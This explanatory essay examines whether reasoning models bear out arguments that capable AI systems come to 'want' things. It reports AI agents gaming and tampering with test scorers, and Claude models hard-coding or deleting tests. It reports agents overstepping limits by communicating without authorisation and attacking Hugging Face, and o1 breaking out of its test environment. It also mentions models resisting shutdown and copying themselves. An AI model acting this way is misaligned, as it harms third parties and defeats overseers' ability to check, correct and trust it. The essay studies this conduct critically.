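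### The Hugging Face incident

The largest case so far took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents (copies of a model that can run commands) and meant to isolate them from the internet and one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

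Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI-safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". This is impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

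The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without using the flaws. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. Most of their joint effort went into finding a way to deceive or tamper with this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to learn how it worked.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have received full marks by submitting what they already had, and the attack could not have raised their scores.

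METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions to their tasks. About 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' work. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, calling it a primary driver of the incident. The two accounts are compatible, since many agents gave both reasons and METR often found the two hard to separate.

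METR had no time to check these classifications in detail. It also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of its analysis, which is awkward because copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that its analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying.

These agents persisted for days in working towards a passing score, through one obstacle after another. But nearly all 700 were copies of one model, and they were reading each other's messages, so they don't count as 700 separate pieces of evidence. Many also joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help, hoping to find something useful, whereas the careful planner in Yudkowsky's argument picks each action for its predicted result.

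The best evidence for something like a motive is that agents helped each other at their own expense. Some ended their own attempts early so that others could learn how the scorer responded. Many of these volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances and had little to lose. But agents also shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some wrote that they wanted to help their "peers" or the "collective", a goal nobody at OpenAI had given them.

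The unauthorised communication could still have an ordinary origin. OpenAI trains some of its models to work in teams, and believes the communication began when the models generalised from that training. Agents may also have treated other agents' requests as instructions. Researchers at OpenAI told METR that these models had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May, so the habit of cooperating appeared in more than one task, but such a habit is different from a plan that continues from task to task.

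Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. These doubts seldom stopped them. One reasoned that the "task [is] impossible, peers doing it" and carried on. But another refused to take part in what it recognised as malicious activity, and a third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access). The agent that had proposed the plan complied. Byrnes had suggested that an AI's wish to act with integrity might override its wish to finish a project, but in this incident that happened only occasionally.

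The agents rarely thought about hiding from people, as opposed to automated checks. METR found between three and six agents that considered warning someone, and none that tried.

### Skill, practice, prompt or reward

There are at least four possible explanations for why the models misbehave in these cases: they are good at search, developers trained them to act on computers for long periods, people worded the task in a certain way, or training rewarded cheating. All four could be partly true, but they have different implications for the 2021–2022 claim. If skill at search is enough, a model trained only to prove theorems would become dangerous as soon as someone gave it tools. If the cause is bad rewards, better checkers might prevent much of the misbehavior.

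There is direct evidence that the reward was at fault in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that complex forms of cheating had become more common as the run went on. Training had then reinforced them. One agent, for example, was asked to recreate a software package, but it obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward.

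The set-up of the test mattered too. The agents had impossible tasks and no acceptable way to give up. This resembles the empty-file experiment, where permission to skip the task nearly eliminated cheating. OpenAI could test whether the same permission would prevent the message board from forming. It might not, since a similar option worked less well in the programming settings. OpenAI also says that the main participants were agents with extremely high reasoning effort.

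The agents clearly needed skill at search to carry out the attack, because a weaker model could not have done it. But being able to carry out the attack doesn't explain why they did.

### Training on mathematics alone

Researchers could test whether skill is enough by training several copies of one model in different ways, then giving every copy the same tools, prompt and chances to cheat. The table shows the rate of cheating each explanation predicts, compared with an untrained copy.

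| Training | If skill at search is enough | If practice at acting is necessary | If a faulty reward is necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, with a formal proof checker | Rises | No change | No change |
| Computer tasks, with reliable checkers | Rises | Rises | No change |
| Computer tasks, with checkers that accept some cheating | Rises | Rises | Rises |

Repeating the test with a prompt that lets the model give up would show how much of any rise depends on the prompt's wording. The copy trained on mathematics is the most informative because it has not been trained to act, and a formal proof checker gives it almost no opportunity to learn to cheat.

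All the copies in the experiment would have to be able to use the tools and find the tricks, since a low rate of cheating might otherwise only reflect incompetence. Researchers would also have to confirm that the mathematical training improved planning outside mathematics. If it didn't, good behaviour might only mean that the skill had stayed within mathematics.

The comparison by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues is close to this design, but their models trained on a mixture of mathematics and programming, and some also trained on a broader set of tasks. The 43% rise outside coding may hint that more than practice on similar tasks is involved, but we can't tell from it whether training on mathematics alone would have produced the rise.

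AI companies could do better, because they have copies of their models from different stages of training. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wants independent investigators to try to trace misbehaviour to particular reinforcement-learning runs and to check whether it appeared suddenly. A full inquiry could take weeks or months. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident did not cover how training produced the behaviour, and METR could not run new tests on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either.

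## How proponents and critics read the results

Since late 2024, many people who followed the 2021 debate have disagreed about what reasoning models prove. Some think the models behave as Yudkowsky and Soares expected. Others think the argument is weaker because models became very good at mathematics and still mostly do what people tell them. Some people also complain that proponents would have claimed support from any outcome.

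Opinions like these are weak evidence because most of the people who offer them already had a position to defend, and they are all interpreting the same scores and incidents. An opinion deserves more weight if its holder predicted what happened or changed their mind afterwards.

### What Yudkowsky made of o1

Before releasing o1, OpenAI tested whether the model could break into computers. In one test, o1 had to exploit a flaw in some software to retrieve a hidden flag, but a set-up mistake stopped the software from starting. o1 scanned the network and found that, because of another set-up mistake, it could reach the program that controlled the software. After briefly trying and failing to find out why the software had not started, o1 launched a new copy with an added command to print the flag, then read the flag from the logs. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* calls this benign and within the normal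 range of troubleshooting, but also says that it showed key elements of power-seeking.

Yudkowsky discussed the episode in his September 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Most of the essay is about why a superintelligence would not leave humanity alone, and he used o1 as an example of an AI that "goes hard". He argued that OpenAI had rewarded chains of thought that ended in correct answers, and that this had taught o1 to notice errors, backtrack and look for other approaches. These habits make a solver good at hard questions, and he thought they also got o1 past the broken software.

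He compared o1 to the chess program Stockfish, which defends every pawn without any passion for winning. A version could be built that gives up a pawn when it is sure to win anyway, but he said this would not be simpler to build. Similarly, he thought there was no equally simple o1 that keeps trying on hard questions but gives up when a test is broken. He conceded that OpenAI might train a version that works hard on ordinary problems and never does anything strange. That training might even last, as long as the problems stayed similar and the model never became smart enough to reflect on what its developers had done to it. But he didn't expect a company that wants smarter and more profitable models to produce such a model by default.

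Readers objected that some game programs play in a relaxed way although nobody designed them to. According to the Go professional Michael Redmond, AlphaGo often gave away points late in games it was certain to win, and finished half a point ahead. HexHex's developers wanted their program, which plays the board game Hex, to finish won games quickly, but penalising long routes to victory either had no effect or made it play worse.

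These examples refute the remark about pawns, but they are weaker evidence against the argument behind it. AlphaGo didn't try to win by a large margin because its training rewarded only winning, and it always played to win. o1's test likewise rewarded only getting the flag. This suggests that a system trained this way will be careless about anything its reward leaves out, which is fairly close to what worries Yudkowsky.

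One reader raised an objection that is harder to answer, that an agent's persistence and ability have separate causes. The reader described an agent as a loop that lists possible actions, predicts their results and then either picks one or gives up. An agent that goes hard almost never gives up, but the reader thought developers could easily reward giving up when people would have preferred it, with little loss of performance elsewhere. The later empty-file experiment supports this view, although permission to give up did less to reduce cheating in programming tasks.

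OpenAI's more recent training can support either side. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, by May 2026 OpenAI was training a model to keep trying when a task seems impossible, such as disproving a conjecture that has stood for decades. If persistence came automatically with ability, the company probably wouldn't need to train for it. But OpenAI presumably trained for it because it thought very hard problems required persistence, and Yudkowsky had predicted that companies would have this incentive.

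### Wanting in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares developed this reading in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. One page of the supplement, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, cites o1's escape from its test environment and says that a screwdriver that can plan its way out of the toolbox is no longer just a tool. It also cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by writing the expected answers into the code. Some users reported that the model then hid these answers in other files, which suggests it had some idea the users wanted something else. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective.

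The supplement uses "want" to describe behaviour, as *Resources for Chapter 3* makes clear, so by this definition o1 wanted the flag whether or not it had feelings.

The explanation of why wanting works relies on the mechanism sense. *The Road to Wanting* begins with a thermostat, which holds a temperature steady but can't predict anything. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater forever. The next example is a wasp that drags a cricket to its burrow and checks inside for problems before bringing the cricket in. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during each check, and one wasp repeated the routine forty times. In another colony, a wasp seemed to learn after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in.

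Yudkowsky and Soares think the second wasp has taken a small step towards planning. The same difference separates a driver who has memorised a list of turns from one who has learned the map and can work out new routes. They think training favours the second kind of driver because memorised responses carry over poorly to new situations, and they stress that the change can happen gradually. This claim is more careful than anything in the 2021 transcripts, and it allows for a reasoning model that recognises most of its moves and plans a few.

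*Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities* argues that this machinery could make an AI dangerous. An AI that learns to save merchants money by cutting a middleman out of a delivery network could use the same skill to notice that its human overseers are slowing it down and find a way around them. Developers can train the AI to avoid anything its overseers would dislike, but Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to training it to believe that the Earth is flat. A capable thinker keeps finding evidence against that belief, such as ships disappearing over the horizon. They think the AI will likewise keep rediscovering that evading its overseers often helps it get things done, because that is also true.

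The comparison with a false belief is imperfect. Correcting an AI's belief that the Earth is flat improves its predictions, but an AI that knows it could evade its overseers and declines to has made no error that better thinking would correct. Its restraint makes it somewhat less successful at the task, so training that rewards only success will gradually remove the restraint. Training that also penalises evasion can avoid this if the developers can detect evasion.

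The same page concedes that strange goals do not follow merely from an AI having goals or machinery that is hard to restrain, and it leaves them to a later chapter. In the o1 episode, the model got around an obstacle to reach a target that OpenAI had chosen, so the episode can't support the whole argument.

Some reviewers found the book's reasoning incomplete. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, thought it more accessible than the earlier writings but much less coherent, with "premises that aren't fully explained". The reply *Contra Collier on IABIED* points out that the catastrophe imagined in the middle of the book deliberately involves AIs that can't improve themselves much, because the core argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability. This answers a complaint about speed but doesn't explain where an AI's unwanted goals would come from.

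### Carlsmith and consequentialism on request

The simplest argument against the claim is that today's models are very capable and usually well behaved. *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil by prompting* makes this point in its title. Commenters there soon disagreed about what counts as dishonesty. One thought others were far too quick to call any untrue statement a lie, and suspected that two people could see the same behaviour and describe it differently.

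*jdp reviews IABIED* claims that Yudkowsky's circle bet everything on a vast space of possible minds "that doesn't actually exist in practice" and lost. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky's circle had only ever used that phrase to mean what the book describes, so the reviewer had misunderstood them all along.

The most careful critic is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who discussed the book in the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* shortly before taking a job at Anthropic. He accepts much of the case for worry. He thinks AI systems may well have alien motives, and that it would be extremely dangerous to rely on such systems to refuse power once they are smarter than people. But he denies that every capable system needs a long-term goal of its own.

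Carlsmith's alternative is an AI that pursues outcomes only because someone has instructed it to. At base, it judges each action by whether doing it would follow its instructions. He uses lying to explain the difference. An agent that wants to tell as few lies as possible will tell one today to prevent itself from telling five next week, while an agent with a rule against lying will refuse today even if it knows that it will tell five lies later as a result. Likewise, an AI that tried to obey as many instructions as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to resist being switched off, while one that simply follows its current instruction would let people switch it off.

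Such an AI could still search very hard for a way to make money or prove a theorem, so it could be consequentialist in the mechanism and behaviour senses but not the motive sense. Christiano had made a similar point in 2023. Ngo's planner for hypothetical situations, which Alexander discussed in *Practically-a-book review* (2022), is an older version of the same idea.

Carlsmith cites the kind of misconduct seen so far as evidence. Models have deceived people, resisted shutdown and tried to copy themselves elsewhere, but he thinks they mostly did so for reasons a person can recognise: they were finishing a task, trying to be helpful or harmless, or playing a character. Some may have come to value survival or power for its own sake. He had not seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue for a strange long-term goal, though he warned that this could change fast.

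The later attack on Hugging Face mostly fits his description, since nearly all the agents were trying to pass the test. The agents that sacrificed their own attempts for the "collective" fit it less well, although helping teammates is a familiar motive.

Carlsmith also disputes the book's argument that strange drives would lead to a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want a little more matter and energy. Carlsmith answers that wanting something a little doesn't mean acting on it. The AI also weighs how content it is without power, how much it dislikes the methods it would have to use, and how bad failure would be. One mild unsatisfied preference would lead it to take over only if doing so had almost no downsides.

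Yudkowsky makes a more theoretical argument that capable agents end up pursuing one consistent goal, because otherwise they would accept wasteful trades like the one with oranges and apples. Carlsmith doubts that this tells us much about real systems. An agent whose rule is always "do not lie now" can have consistent preferences at every moment, even though no single fixed goal describes its behaviour over time. The size of the loss also matters, and he suggests that a person who wants to get ahead in the world would do better to go to the gym or take a public speaking class than to make their preferences consistent enough to avoid such trades.

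Carlsmith himself sets out the strongest objection to his alternative. Companies will want AIs that pursue results over months or years, and an AI that must obey the law will find it harder to make money than one that needn't. A strong search therefore tends towards plans that get around its constraints. If lying is forbidden, for example, it may find a harmful plan that involves no lies. Carlsmith agrees that this danger is real, especially for an AI with a huge number of ways to seize control, and part of his answer is to limit what the AI can do. His position is much closer to Yudkowsky's than is the view that good behaviour in current models refutes Yudkowsky.

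### Having the evidence both ways

Carlsmith also accuses people who worry about alignment of trying to "have the evidence both ways". He says they treat a model's bad behavior in unfamiliar situations as a warning, such as that of Microsoft's chatbot Bing ("Sydney") in 2023, but rarely count good behavior in such situations as reassurance.

A commenter under *GPT-o1* had made a sharper version of this complaint in 2024, arguing that the problem with o1 can't be both that it lies about following your instructions and that it follows them too faithfully. "We cannot have it both ways," the commenter wrote, adding that such claims appeared after every experiment of this kind.

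Both complaints can be true when instructions conflict. The OpenAI model that published its results on a public website obeyed the benchmark's instructions and disobeyed its user's. But someone who makes both complaints should say whose instructions the model followed and whom it deceived. Otherwise, any behaviour will seem to confirm the fear.

A defender could reply that bad cases are more informative. Suppose pessimists expect misconduct in 30% of unfamiliar situations and optimists expect it in 10%. A bad case is three times as likely if the pessimists are right than if the optimists are. A good case is only 90/70, or about 1.3, times as likely if the optimists are right, so it takes between four and five good cases to offset one bad one. This is a reason to give failures more attention but not to ignore successes, which people have now seen in enormous numbers.

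Sceptics about AI's abilities also tend to find fault whether models do well or badly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, collected reactions to the 2025 gold medals in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. One researcher had criticised some other models for doing badly. Someone remarked that if they had done well, he would have complained that they were overfitted to the test, and he agreed, because he thought they were. Mowshowitz thought the medals mattered mostly because general-purpose models had won them without tools, though he admitted that nobody knew how far the skill would carry over.

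### Forecasts made before the results

Forecasts are the best protection against reading results to suit oneself, but the two sides made few about search or goals. The best known is the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky on an olympiad gold medal. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky explained that they settled on it only after he had named several events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. These included ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, and someone spending $10 trillion on training one model. Christiano also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky could make some surprising predictions too. They found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time.

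So they bet on the olympiad mainly because it would give a result on a set date. After the market on the question resolved, one commenter admitted they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were". This describes the problem fairly, since the bet had mostly been about how fast AI would progress.

Many people were wrong about the pace of AI progress, including some who later built the systems. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's medal, had forecast in 2021 that AI would score 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025. In *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, he recalls thinking everyone else's forecasts were too optimistic.

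The table compares earlier expectations about search and wanting with what happened.

| Person | View before 2024 | What happened | How well it held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Bigger networks of the same kind would probably not be enough, and stronger systems would search more deeply | Reasoning models combined large language models with reinforcement learning and longer reasoning | Well on deeper search, but less well on how different the new systems would be |
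| Soares | Models would come to want things, in the behaviour sense, as they got better at long tasks | Models became more persistent and sometimes got around restrictions | Well, although developers also trained for persistence |
| Christiano | Users can change what a model wants through the prompt, and models rewarded in many settings are likely to want reward | Prompts strongly affected cheating, and some models worked hard to please their graders | Well on both points, but he lost the bet on gold |
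| Ngo | Systems could become very good at understanding before they became good at seeking power | Models won gold medals without tools, and later models attacked computer systems when they could act | Fairly well so far, but a short interval is weak support |

Soares probably has the best claim to have predicted the results. In 2023 he said that models would increasingly want things as they improved at long tasks, and this has been a good guide to their behaviour. It was also a rather safe prediction, since he defined wanting as the kind of persistence that long tasks require.

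Soares was less clear about what would prove him wrong. In the discussion of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a participant asked him to name a task that AI could not do before it wanted things. The participant suspected that Soares would choose something like going to the Moon, and would still be writing similar essays once AI had made research ten times faster. Someone replied with a test that Soares had proposed elsewhere, in which developers would train a model only on data from before 1990, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it arrived at ideas like those of later alignment researchers. This is a good test of originality, and a proof by a model trained on modern data doesn't replace it, but the test wouldn't show much about whether the model wants things.

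Christiano is the clearest example of someone who promised beforehand to change his mind. He promised to revise his views on how soon and how suddenly powerful AI would arrive, but not on whether solving hard problems requires dangerous goals. Yudkowsky's position on that question has hardly changed. The book's example of a map-reading driver is a newer illustration of the argument he made to Ngo about books of regulations.

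### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

Whether o1 "wanted" the flag is mostly a question of definition. Someone who accepts all of OpenAI's account can still say no, meaning that o1 had no lasting interest in flags. A participant in the 2023 discussion had suggested that critics who say language models don't want things should instead say that the models have no preferences that stay coherent over time, unless a prompt or surrounding software gives them some. The participant agreed with that statement and saw no conflict with their own past or present views. This wording removes much of the disagreement between Soares's defenders and Christiano's.

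Other disagreements are about substance rather than wording. One is whether AI has yet solved the kind of problem that the original claim was about. In one online discussion, participants considered whether all the mathematical results produced by AI so far were "conceptually stale". One of them leaned towards yes, explaining that when the best mathematicians do great work, others need weeks or months to learn new ways of thinking before they can follow it. If no AI proof has required this, the hardest part of the claim remains untested. Mathematicians can settle the question by studying the proofs.

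A more serious factual dispute is whether good behaviour in today's models will last. It recurs in the comments on *The Problem*, an essay in which MIRI argues that building smarter-than-human AI this decade would be catastrophic. Yudkowsky compares developers to people raising a dragon. However much experience they get with a small one, they have only one chance to be right about the dragon that can burn down the city. He imagines two dozen things changing between the AIs whose failures people can observe and the AIs whose failures would kill them. Even if careful developers had seen early signs of twelve and foreseen another six, the remaining six could surprise them.

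A critic replied that a difference between two situations doesn't make failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The critic said Yudkowsky would have to explain which feature of more powerful AI would make current methods fail. But the critic agreed that it would be foolish to trust an AI with great power just because it had behaved well when it had none, particularly if it might be hiding its intentions.

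Yudkowsky answered that the methods were already failing, because Claude Sonnet was deleting tests that its code could not pass. The critic thought the same methods would probably keep working through roughly another tenfold increase in effective computing power, if developers first controlled such cheating and then increased the models' power slowly. This claim is at least partly testable, but nobody can directly check Yudkowsky's main fear beforehand because it concerns what happens after the last safe test.

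Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said in The Cognitive Revolution interview *RL's a Hell of a Drug* that he thinks current models mostly seek reward or try to satisfy a grader, and that he doubts they are secretly working towards a lasting goal. But he said a model with such a goal could behave exactly like one that is only trying to pass its test, and he expects the two to become harder to tell apart as companies train models on longer tasks.
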